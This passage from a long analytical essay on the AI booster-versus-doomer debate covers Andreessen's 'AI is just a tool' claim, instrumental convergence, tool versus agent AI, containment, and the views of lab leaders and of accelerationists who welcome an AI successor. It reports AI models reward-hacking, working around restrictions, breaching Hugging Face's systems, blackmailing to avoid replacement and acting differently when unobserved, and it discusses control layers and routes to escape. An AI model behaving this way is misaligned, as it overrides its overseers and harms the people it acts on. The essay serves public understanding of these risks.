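| Acharya | Runs whole business processes, but weak at original ideas (September 2026) | – | "Autocatalytic", with no fast takeoff | People choose the direction and approve risky changes |
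| LeCun | Language models less smart than a cat (2024) | Eventually, by another route | No sudden event (2024) | Engineers build in objectives and guardrails |
| Ng | Very useful, but AGI is overhyped (2025) | – | – | Killer robots too remote to worry about (2015) |

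## The argument that software has no goals of its own

In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen gave the most detailed argument of any of the six boosters that AI will stay under human control. If he is right, the chance that capable AI pursues goals, which is the second figure in the worked example, is close to zero.

### Andreessen's argument, step by step

Andreessen started from a story that people have told since *Frankenstein*, in which a technology rises up and destroys its makers, and asked why AI would do such a thing. His answer, which Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes at length, comes to this:

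1. AI is mathematics and code running on computers.
2. It did not evolve, so it has no inherited drive to compete for survival.
3. Only living things want anything or have goals.
4. So AI has no goals, and it will not turn on people.

In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", Marc Andreessen wrote that AI "doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive", and that it will not come alive any more than a toaster will.

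The toaster comparison rules out malice, but a machine can do great harm without any. Toasters can burn houses down, which is why they have to meet safety standards. Yudkowsky has argued since the 2000s that an AI could kill people without hating them, just because it had some other use for their atoms.

Andreessen also describes AI as "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". In 2023 nobody would have disputed the first three claims, but he set out to answer whether people will keep controlling AI, and here he assumes that they will. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder from another venture capital firm, Point Nine, jokes that his "not alive" sentence could win a prize for packing so many "questionable assumptions and illogical conclusions" into so few words.

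AI is mathematics and code. Andreessen drew a political conclusion from this in March 2024, when he tweeted that "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips". At a conference that November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, replied that a neuron sums up signals and fires, so the brain is just maths as well, and by the same logic nobody should have been afraid of Hitler (Fortune, 2024). The comparison is crude, but the argument is sound. "Mathematics and code" describes a spreadsheet and a missile's guidance system equally well, so the description doesn't show which of them is dangerous. A program that sends a payment instruction to a bank moves real money, so it is no answer to say that a computer's simulation of a storm gets nobody wet.

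A heat-seeking missile is also a problem for the claim that only living things have goals. It measures the angle between its own heading and an aircraft's hot exhaust, and moves its fins to reduce that angle. If the pilot swerves, the missile turns to follow. It feels nothing, but that doesn't make the pilot any safer. Andreessen could say that the missile has no goal *of its own*, because an engineer gave it one. That is true, but the danger comes from how well the missile pursues the goal, wherever the goal came from.

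Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and one of the best-known academic critics of the doomers, also rejects this step of Andreessen's argument. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he explains purpose as feedback, in which a system compares the current state of things with a goal state and acts to close the gap. He applies this to both animals and machines. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he writes that as machines become more sophisticated, it "starts to look like hominid chauvinism" to insist that they aren't really trying to do anything. Seymour, the Jacobin writer, has little else in common with Andreessen but agrees with him on this point, saying that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat. Pinker could accept the comparison and add that a thermostat does have a very simple goal.

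Andreessen is right that AI systems have not inherited the instincts of animals that fought over food, since they are not descended from any. But engineers train a modern model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They start with a network of random numbers, run it on a task, adjust the numbers in whatever direction improves the score, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Behaviour that raises the score tends to stay, so if the score depends on finishing difficult tasks, training will favour persistence and finding ways round obstacles. This doesn't mean a model will crave status, but Andreessen's conclusion requires that training produce no goals at all. Models also learn from a vast amount of text by people, who did evolve and have written a good deal about revenge and escape.

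### Three meanings of "tool"

When people call AI a tool, they may mean that it is not alive, that it does what its user asks, or that it belongs to someone who answers for what it does. Andreessen moves from the first meaning to the second as if they were the same, but a well-known accident shows that they aren't.

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. The program checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris worried that administrators would fake the answer to keep it out, so he had it install itself one time in seven even when the answer was yes. That rate was far too high, and the copies piled up until thousands of machines slowed to a crawl. The program wasn't alive, and a court convicted Morris in 1990 for releasing it, but it didn't do what he wanted.

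A good sheepdog is alive and has wants, yet it does what the shepherd asks. So knowing whether something is alive isn't enough to tell whether it will obey.

Holding owners responsible for damage gives them a reason to prevent it. This works less well when the damage is more than anyone could pay for, or when nobody can find the owner. Andreessen's argument is therefore in tension with his policies, because he wants governments to let open-source AI spread without barriers, as Wladawsky-Berger reports. Once strangers have downloaded and adapted a model, people still own and use every copy, but the model's maker can't correct or withdraw those copies.

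Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, is as sure as Andreessen that AI is not alive, but he doesn't take this as proof that it will be harmless. In an interview, *Jerry Kaplan on AI Doomers* (Lehmann, 2026), he dismissed the fear that AI systems will come alive and rise up as "complete and absolute nonsense". He compared chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite. But he said that agents are different because they act as well as talk, and he worries about cybersecurity and product liability.

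### Pinker on intelligence and motive

Pinker's argument is better than Andreessen's because it doesn't depend on machines lacking goals. He writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. In people, intelligence comes with a desire to beat rivals and amass resources, because natural selection is competitive and produced both. Designers could make an intelligent machine without that desire. Pinker suggests in *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book, that such a machine could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures so generous that they barbecue themselves for people to eat.

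Doomers agree with most of this. One of the foundations of Bostrom's case is the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It implies that intelligence doesn't bring kindness any more than it brings a lust for power.

They disagree with Pinker over a further idea, instrumental convergence, which is that many different goals make the same intermediate steps useful. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so on this account a machine could seek power without being ambitious.

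Pinker was still arguing with the doomers in November 2026, when *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker 2026) opened with the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario co-written by the blogger Scott Alexander. In that ending, a superintelligence kills nearly everyone because people have become an "impediment" to its factories and solar panels. Pinker finds the story incredible, but whatever its other faults, it doesn't confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. He has long accused doomers of that mistake, saying they project alpha-male ambition onto machines.

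Some critics have studied instrumental convergence more closely. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what an ideally rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found some tendency to leave less to chance, to keep its desires unchanged, and to prefer choices that leave more options open. He didn't find the rest of Bostrom's list, which includes acquiring resources, and concluded that the tendencies he did find support the prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best. *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) goes further and argues that the idea, though it greatly influences forecasts of AI takeover, is defined too vaguely to predict much.

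These are serious objections to treating power-seeking as nearly certain. But Gallow's result concerns random desires, whereas companies train their systems to finish long and difficult tasks, and staying switched on and having access to things are plainly useful for those. Experiments are needed to find out how strong the tendency is in actual systems, since neither the "it's just code" argument nor the coffee robot example shows this.

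Pinker also argues against the fear that an AI would cause a disaster by following an instruction too literally. He calls such stories self-refuting because they require an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to see that people who ask for happiness don't want permanent dopamine drips. He says intelligence includes choosing actions that balance conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means.

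That is a good reply to some of the older thought experiments, and today's chatbots understand loosely worded requests very well. But it doesn't fit with what he says about motive. If being smart is different from wanting something, a machine could know exactly what its user meant without having any tendency to do it, just as a con artist can understand a victim's wishes without being inclined to fulfill them.

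### Designers, tests and repairs

The boosters' best case is about how people build technology and has little to do with whether AI is alive. Pinker makes it most clearly in Popular Science, where he says AI is like any other technology in that people develop it gradually, design it to meet several conditions, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it. He quotes Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" because they just call it building bridges. But Russell has warned for years that AI is not yet built that way, so his remark is better evidence of what the field should aim for than of what it does.

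Designers choose a system's objective by deciding what to reward, but the system may learn something else that earns the reward. In 2016 Amodei and Jack Clark, both then at OpenAI, described an AI player they had trained on a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for points, assuming that a player who scored well would also finish the race. Instead, it found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished, but scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

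Carlsmith (2025) argues that AIs with quite alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. His paper, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, is a critique of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It disputes the idea, which doomers sometimes seem to assume, that designers would have to get an AI's motives exactly right. The designers' job is easier on this view, because they need reliable behaviour in a limited range of high-stakes situations rather than a machine that fully shares human values. They still have to achieve that reliability and check it.

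A developer can check by testing an agent before release, but a proper test requires letting the agent act, and some of the incidents of 2026 happened during tests.

The boosters' strongest reply is that engineers can find faults and correct them one at a time. At a G20 event in September 2026, Huang compared AI to cars, which became safer as they advanced, according to Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*. Cars are a fair precedent for learning from failure, but an awkward one for anyone who opposes regulation, since much of the improvement came from laws on seat belts and crash tests, and many people died first. Correcting faults one at a time works when people can see each failure and survive it, and the machine doesn't interfere with the repair. So far AI has met those conditions well enough. Doomers say that a system more capable than its makers might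 fail in a way that violates all three conditions at once, and that a record of repairing weaker systems can't show that it won't.

### The older dispute over tool AI

People who worry about AI were arguing about tools more than ten years before Andreessen's essay, and they used the word more narrowly. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. One of his objections was that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent.

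Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. He imagined a far more powerful program that worked the same way. Given a quantity to maximise, it would calculate the best action and report it to a person, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives. An agent would make the same calculation but carry out the action itself. Since the calculation was the same, he suggested, people could have the benefits of superintelligence without giving up control.

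Yudkowsky replied that this was harder than it looked. A driver can judge a route at a glance, but a plan for curing a disease might have thousands of steps that no person could check. The program would also have to choose how to summarise the plan, and a summary that got people to approve the plan might not be honest.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He granted that tools might be safer but argued that agents would outcompete them. He said agents are better at acting because they don't wait for a person to approve each step, a delay that is fatal in a business such as share trading. He also thought agents would be better at thinking, because a system that can choose which data to look at, when to run a calculation and what to look up will learn faster than one that can only use what it is given. Companies would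 therefore end up building agents even if all they wanted was the best answers.

For a few years Karnofsky seemed to have the better argument. The chatbots of 2022 and 2023 were broadly tools in his sense, very general and quite passive. Then companies trained models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, gave them search engines and computers, and let them run for hours. The models improved at both acting and answering, much as Branwen had predicted. It had also proved easy to turn a tool into an agent, since a few lines of code can prompt a chatbot for the next step, carry it out, report the result and repeat.

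Some safety researchers still want tool AI, but they now think people would have to build it on purpose. In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a design called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part would produce competing theories to explain what it observes. Another would weigh those theories to answer questions, with an estimate of its uncertainty. The system would have no goals in the world. They also suggest using it as a guard that would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that probability is above some threshold. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the design.

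Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, makes a more political argument in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and thinks the danger comes from combining them. A system that predicts protein structures, for example, is intelligent but not general or autonomous. He wants governments to limit the computing power used for the largest systems and to impose the strictest liability on any that combine all three properties, to give companies a reason to build tools instead.

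Andreessen, Bengio and Aguirre could all agree that AI should be a tool, but Andreessen thinks every AI system already is one. Bengio expects to need years of research to build a powerful AI system that is a tool, and Aguirre thinks doing so would require a change in the law. If Bengio or Aguirre is right, developers can end up building systems that are not tools, and commercial pressure will probably lead them to do so.

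### What boosters concede by selling agents

A company that sells agents is selling the goal-directed behaviour that Andreessen said machines couldn't have. Acharya's self-running loops, from Andreessen's own firm, are an example. Buyers don't have to believe that such a system wants anything, but they will find it hard to argue that software has no goals in any sense that matters for safety.

Nvidia's actions reveal more than anyone's choice of words. On 28 September 2026 the company released its Open Agent Safety Platform, which Hong describes as having two layers. OpenShell puts each agent in an isolated environment and restricts its access to files, tools, networks and credentials. Sentry runs on separate hardware, Nvidia's data processing units, and monitors the agent from outside. Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine and stop the agent within milliseconds if it tries to cross its software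 boundary.

An outside layer makes sense only if an agent might get past the inner one. Engineers also build firewalls against ordinary faults, so the platform doesn't show that Nvidia secretly agrees with the doomers. The platform may also be good for business, since guarding agents takes chips, as Hong notes. But Huang's position now rests on the claim that engineers can contain agents that overstep. The press release quotes him as saying that society will realise AI's potential only "if we solve AI safety", which implies that the nature of software doesn't already guarantee safety.

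*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the company's draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft's models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Such rules are useful only for a system that might otherwise keep going when told to stop, and by writing them Microsoft treats obedience as something to train into the system.

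Anthropic's experience shows why a company might want that rule about failing. In October 2026, it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction when they should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal and cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. The more serious case that year was at OpenAI, whose models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. A vice president of Nvidia told reporters that its new platform could have stopped the breach if labs had been using it for model evaluation.

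Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* that such incidents show how limited the models' generality is. They discuss the Hugging Face breach and an earlier test by Anthropic, in which one of its models blackmailed a fictional employee to avoid being replaced. They call language models "plot extenders", which continue whatever course of action the context has begun and can't recognize when it has become absurd. A truly general intelligence, they argue, would question the instruction.

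They may well be right about the cause, but Hugging Face would have had the same damage to repair either way. If overstepping comes from a lack of general intelligence, as they argue, it should become rarer as models improve, even without better safeguards. If it comes from training that rewards finishing the task, better models may instead overstep more skilfully.

### Whether escaping control is a capability

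The claim that boosters and doomers mostly disagree about control depends on treating capability and control as separate matters. A defender of the shared-error thesis could object that escaping human control is itself a capability, since it takes skill to find a flaw in a sandbox or deceive an overseer. In that case, a booster who says that people will stay in charge may only be saying that AI won't be very capable, at least at escaping control.

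The objection is partly right, and the worked example can show which part. The imaginary doomer put the chance that control fails, given capable and goal-directed AI, at 0.6, and the booster put it at 0.05. Leave aside cases in which a person deliberately misuses the system. Control then fails if at some point the system takes actions that its overseers have ruled out, and they can't stop it:

P(control fails) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

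"Attempt" refers only to behaviour here, as "agency" does. The doomer's 0.6 might come from a 0.75 chance of an attempt and a 0.8 chance that it succeeds. A booster could accept the 0.8 and still reach 0.05 by putting the chance of an attempt at about 6 per cent. Andreessen held this kind of view in 2023, when he thought AI had no motive to turn on anyone, and it involves no disagreement with the doomer about ability. Another booster could accept that an attempt is 75 per cent likely and put its chance of success at about 7 per cent. Nvidia's platform is for people who think like this, and they do seem to disagree with the doomer about what AI can do.

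Even so, success depends on more than the system's ability. Prisons hold plenty of people who are cleverer than their guards, because the guards control the keys and the walls. Carlsmith separates control over an AI's motivations from control over its options, and the people who deploy the AI largely determine its options. Someone could expect AI to surpass every human expert and also expect containment to hold, without contradiction, if security were good enough and companies kept their passwords from the system.

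Pinker used to make a version of this argument, writing that without human cooperation, an AI bent on power would be "an impotent brain in a vat". He quoted the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who pointed out that a superintelligence with a design for a faster chip would still need a factory, a power supply and materials from all over the world. This is still a good argument against an overnight takeoff, but it has become a weaker argument for containment because companies now provide that cooperation as a product. They connect agents to email, bank accounts and other people's computers, since customers have little use for an agent that can't act in the outside world.

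Pinker also mentions HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which the astronaut Dave disables with a screwdriver, but by then HAL has killed the rest of the crew. Pinker's advice about a malevolent computer that nobody could switch off is "Don't build one", and Yudkowsky gives the same advice.

The overlap between the two disputes also depends on whether an AI can gain some skills without others. Pinker describes intelligence as a collection of gadgets, each suited to its own kind of problem. If so, developers might build an excellent programmer that was bad at breaking into computers, and boosters could promise nearly every useful skill while expecting the dangerous ones to lag behind. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training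 in each. Skills needed for both useful work and escape are even harder to separate, because finding a flaw in a program is the same task whether the aim is to fix it or to break in.

A booster who accepts that AI will do most mental work better than people can't also say that it will be too incompetent to escape human control, because that work includes computer security and persuasion. Ng's test for AGI, for example, lets the judge choose the assignment, and a judge could ask the system to find a way out of its own sandbox. A booster who expects AI to pass that test has to argue that it won't try to escape, that companies will restrict what it can reach, or that other AI systems will guard it. If he relies on AI guards, he also needs a reason to trust them.

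Developers can measure fairly directly how often a model can break out of a sealed environment, by telling it to try and counting its successes. Measuring how often it would try without being asked is much harder, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in one.

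## Boosters who expect what doomers expect

None of the six boosters who call AI a tool leads a company that builds the most capable models. Amodei of Anthropic, Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk, who owns xAI, do lead such companies. All four promise that AI will transform the world and warn that it could wreck it, "sometimes in the same breath", as Axios' *The AI twilight zone* put it in September 2026. They are the strongest examples for the shared-error thesis, which also fits a smaller group of accelerationists, who expect AI to take over from humanity and think it should.

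### One machine, two essays

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei defined "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It would be able to use a computer as a remote worker does and complete tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own. Its owner would be able to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years.

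Amodei reasoned that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as gene editing, drives more than half of progress in biology. A few researchers make these discoveries, often several each, and often long after the discoveries became possible. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR gene editing, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. Amodei concluded that having many more talented researchers could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. He didn't expect this to happen overnight, because intelligence can't remove every delay. Cells still need time to grow, and clinical trials take years.

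In January 2026 he wrote about the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeating his definition of powerful AI almost word for word. He asked what a national security adviser should think if 50 million of these geniuses appeared somewhere in about 2027. He thought they would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if they chose to. Even if they did exactly as they were told, a terrorist could use them to make a plague, a dictator could use them to seize power, and they might put much of the population out of work.

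The first three premises of the shared-error thesis are therefore true of Amodei. He believes that AI will soon outdo people at most mental work, and both his promise and his warning depend on that belief. He also fits Bender's description of boosters and doomers unusually well, since he wrote in 2024 that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" unless the risks derail it.

Amodei shares the doomers' premise about AI's agency as well as its capability. He stressed that he was describing AI as a virtual biologist that designs experiments and has them carried out, not as "merely a tool to analyze data". Andreessen can promise abundance while denying that software has goals, but Amodei can't, because he expects the cures to come from systems that work towards a goal for weeks. If such systems turned out to be impossible, much of the benefit he expects would disappear along with the danger.

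### Difficult but achievable

Amodei disagrees with the strongest doomers about controlling AI. In the January essay he rejected the view that a trained AI is as unlikely to turn on people as a robot vacuum cleaner, pointing out that developers had already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat. But he also rejected the view that training will inevitably produce AI that seeks power. He said people who hold this view mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for proof and assume that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are more complicated than that. In his account, models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and later training selects among them.

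One of Anthropic's experiments gives some support to both Amodei's fear and his optimism. The researchers told Claude not to cheat, then trained it in environments where cheating was possible. It cheated, then began to behave destructively in other ways too. Amodei's explanation is that it had decided it must be a "bad person". The researchers fixed this strange problem simply by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand the environments. But Amodei thinks there are probably a vast number of such traps, and that developers may notice some of them too late. Testing may not reveal them either. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internals to make it believe it wasn't being evaluated, its behaviour got worse.

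Doomers were not persuaded. In the discussion of *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, one reader objected that what Amodei calls a hidden assumption is "a carefully argued conclusion". The argument is roughly that a system has to pursue its objectives more consistently as it takes on longer and harder tasks. Amodei partly agrees, saying that models become more coherent over long periods as they improve. Today's models may therefore be a poor guide to the ones he worries about most. This weakens his reassurance but doesn't show that disaster is inevitable.

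*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) reports that many heads of AI companies agree with doomers that a superintelligence could outmanoeuvre any human effort to control it if developers built it before they had solved the problem of giving it the right aims. They are just more optimistic that someone will solve that problem in time. Amadori and colleagues work at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, and the AI company Conjecture, so they have a reason to stress this agreement, but Amodei's essays support their claim.

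They also list estimates of the risk: over 95 per cent for Yudkowsky, and 10 to 25 per cent for Amodei, whose estimate includes deliberate misuse. The four steps in the worked example would have to average nearly 99 per cent each to produce Yudkowsky's figure. If capability is 90 per cent likely and agency is certain (illustrative numbers, not Amodei's), Amodei's estimate implies a chance of at most 11 to 28 per cent that people lose control and never regain it, and less if much of his estimate is for misuse. The imaginary doomer put that chance at 42 per cent and the imaginary booster at 1 per cent. So even about control, Amodei may well be closer to the doomer than to a booster like Andreessen.

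He rejects the label "doomer" in both essays, and wrote in January that "our odds are good". But if a 10 to 25 per cent chance is substantial, he is a doomer in the ordinary sense as well as a booster.

On 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. During OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes his estimate that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Such an attack would be a very serious crime, but it would fall far short of extinction and wouldn't require AI with the abilities of a "country of geniuses".

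In January Amodei wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and thought stronger rules should wait for stronger evidence. By September Anthropic was asking for a law that would let the government block unsafe models. Amodei wrote that the company had sought a "middle way" between not building AI and building it recklessly, but that the last few months had convinced him of the need for "even more prudence", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. He still intended to build AI, though he had become less confident about controlling it.

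### Altman, Hassabis and Musk

Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He co-founded OpenAI that December. In January 2023 he told an interviewer that the good case was so good that describing it made a person sound crazy, and that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". A few months later he, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026).

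Altman quickly agreed with Amodei's call in September 2026. OpenAI had already said in August that it would slow work on its model Astra because of cybersecurity concerns. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped companies would slow down voluntarily until they had common safety standards. Pachocki evidently thinks the problem is unsolved but solvable. Yudkowsky would object to "much longer" because he wants companies to stop now.

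Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and he has said that AI may one day help cure all disease. He won't give a number for the risk of catastrophe but calls it "non-zero", and describes himself as a cautious optimist.

In 2014, Musk compared building AI to summoning a demon. He has since put the chance that it annihilates humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, while saying that the likely benefits outweigh the danger. He wrote in September that "Dario is right", although Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres. Musk's safety plan relies less on control than the others' plans do. When he launched xAI in 2023, he said that a maximally curious AI would want to keep humanity because people are more interesting than their absence. He is hoping that AI will want this, and his plan doesn't help much if it doesn't.

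Huang told CBS that executives who stir up such fears "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", as Hong reported. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making the case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. These suspicions are reasonable, and rules that block rivals' models would benefit a company in Anthropic's position. But Musk and Altman warned about extinction before either had an AI company to promote, so marketing can't fully explain their beliefs.

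### A tool or a creature

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and said that people had a great deal of control over it. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, seemed to contradict him directly in a speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). Clark recalled seeing frightening shapes in his dark bedroom as a child, then switching on the light and finding clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people switch on the light and find "true creatures". He added that some people were spending tremendous amounts of money to convince the public that AI was "just a tool".

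Clark calls AI a "creature" without meaning that it is alive or conscious. He says his fears and policies would be the same whether a model that appears to know its situation is self-aware or only playing a part. Either way, something complicated is going on inside the model that its makers can't fully explain or predict. He thinks developers grow these systems more than they design them, and he finds that frightening.

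Andreessen and Clark could therefore agree that AI isn't alive, but they disagree about whether its makers can rely on it to do what they want. Altman and Clark were also talking about different systems. Altman was discussing GPT-4, which in 2023 mostly answered questions, whereas Clark was speaking soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could work on a programming task for hours. Altman might well have been right about GPT-4 and Clark about Claude Sonnet 4.5.

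The companies still disagree about what they should build. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution that Amodei says encourages the model to think of itself as a particular type of person. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in an August 2025 essay that companies should build AI for people, not to be a person. A year earlier, he had told a TED audience that AI was best understood as something like a new digital species.

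Clark also sorts people in a way that critics such as Bender might recognise. He uses "technology pessimists" for people who think AGI is impossible, and "technology optimists" for people who think that someone can build it, that it is powerful and confusing, and that it might arrive soon. Yudkowsky is a technology optimist by this definition. Clark counts himself as one, and says he is also optimistic about aligning AI but "deeply afraid".

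### Accelerationists who want a successor

Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism (e/acc), wants companies to build AI quickly for different reasons. Writing as Beff Jezos, he published "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets" with an anonymous co-author in July 2022. They argued that physics favours civilisations that capture and use more energy, and that people should help this process along. They wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for life and intelligence, and that intelligence would have to move onto other hardware to spread to the stars.

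Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has made the case more carefully. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" he asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient, and urged people to prepare for succession instead of resisting it. Two years later he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an argument in four steps:

1. Nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, so people have no agreed plan for how to run the world.
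2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that digital intelligence, or people augmented by it, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. "Inevitably" is too strong, because governments agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals without a world authority to make them do it, and the cleverest people don't usually run countries. But doomers accept most of the steps in his argument, and Yudkowsky calls for a ban to prevent the outcome Sutton describes. Sutton isn't relying on AI companies' publicity, since he told Patel that language models lack real goals and don't learn from experience, and he expects a different method to work.

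In the worked example, "risk" meant the chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Sutton could put a figure close to 1 in every column, get a higher "risk" than most doomers, and still welcome the result. The formula gives the probability of an outcome but not how bad it would be, so values are a fourth possible source of the dispute, besides capability, control and timing. Values also make p(doom) harder to interpret, because someone who welcomes AI successors can sincerely put the chance of catastrophe near zero while expecting an outcome Yudkowsky would call a catastrophe.

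This disagreement has divided boosters. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes Google co-founder Larry Page arguing with Musk late into the night at a party. Neither disputed that superhuman AI was possible, but Page thought digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and accused Musk of being "specieist" for siding with humans.

The disagreement is about facts as well as values. Many doomers, including Yudkowsky, don't object in principle to nonhuman minds, but they expect an AI built with present methods to fill the universe with something worthless, perhaps with nobody there to experience it. Daniel Faggella, a writer who hopes that humanity will produce a "worthy successor", wants international governance of AI partly because he doubts that the current race to build AI will produce one. Sutton would need to show that the successor is likely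 to be good, and its intelligence isn't enough to show this if an intelligent system can have almost any goal.

People can also agree about the risk and still disagree about whether to take it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considered only the interests of people alive now. If they have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400, building it lengthens their expected lives unless the chance that it kills them is above about 97 per cent. Bostrom still favours a short pause late in development to make it safer. But someone who also counts everyone who might live in the future would find even a small chance of extinction appalling.

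### A family within the camp

Torres's claim that boosters and doomers are having a family dispute fits these people. Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many of them interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. But Torres's map, which puts accelerationism and effective altruism an inch apart, doesn't show how far apart boosters and doomers are on whether to race ahead with AI or ban it, which governments have to decide.

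Nobody has counted how many boosters belong to this family. The heads of the leading labs are few, but they direct the work under debate, and many of their employees share their concern. In July 2026 more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help plan a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Andreessen, Huang, Sacks, Acharya, LeCun and Ng are outside the family, and so presumably are most of the investors and business owners who simply expect AI to make money.

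Boosters who want a successor seem to be much rarer. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch has recalled that more than 5 per cent of the AI professionals with whom he had discussed extinction thought it morally acceptable, and about another 5 per cent thought it would be good. This is weak evidence because it relies on his memory of his own conversations.

Counting everyone who uses the label e/acc would overstate the number of boosters who expect what doomers expect. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, Ingram (2025) describes the movement as people who want to press ahead because they believe AI will solve humanity's problems, and does not mention a successor to humanity. In his 2023 Techno-Optimist Manifesto, Andreessen named Beff Jezos among the "patron saints", but also wrote that people will always be "masters of technology, not mastered by technology".

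When boosters and doomers share a belief about AI, that isn't evidence that the belief is wrong, even if they also share an intellectual history. Supporters and opponents of a nuclear power station both believe, correctly, that splitting uranium releases an enormous amount of energy. But if Altman learned to take AGI seriously partly from Yudkowsky, their agreement is weaker evidence for that view than if they had reached it separately.

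## Safety advocates who reject the labs' claims

Premise 2 of the shared-error thesis is only that doomers, like boosters, believe in powerful AI. Many critics add that doomers got this belief from the companies. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue agents and coming disaster generate press coverage and impress investors. If doomers are repeating a sales pitch, they should tend to believe what the companies say about AI.

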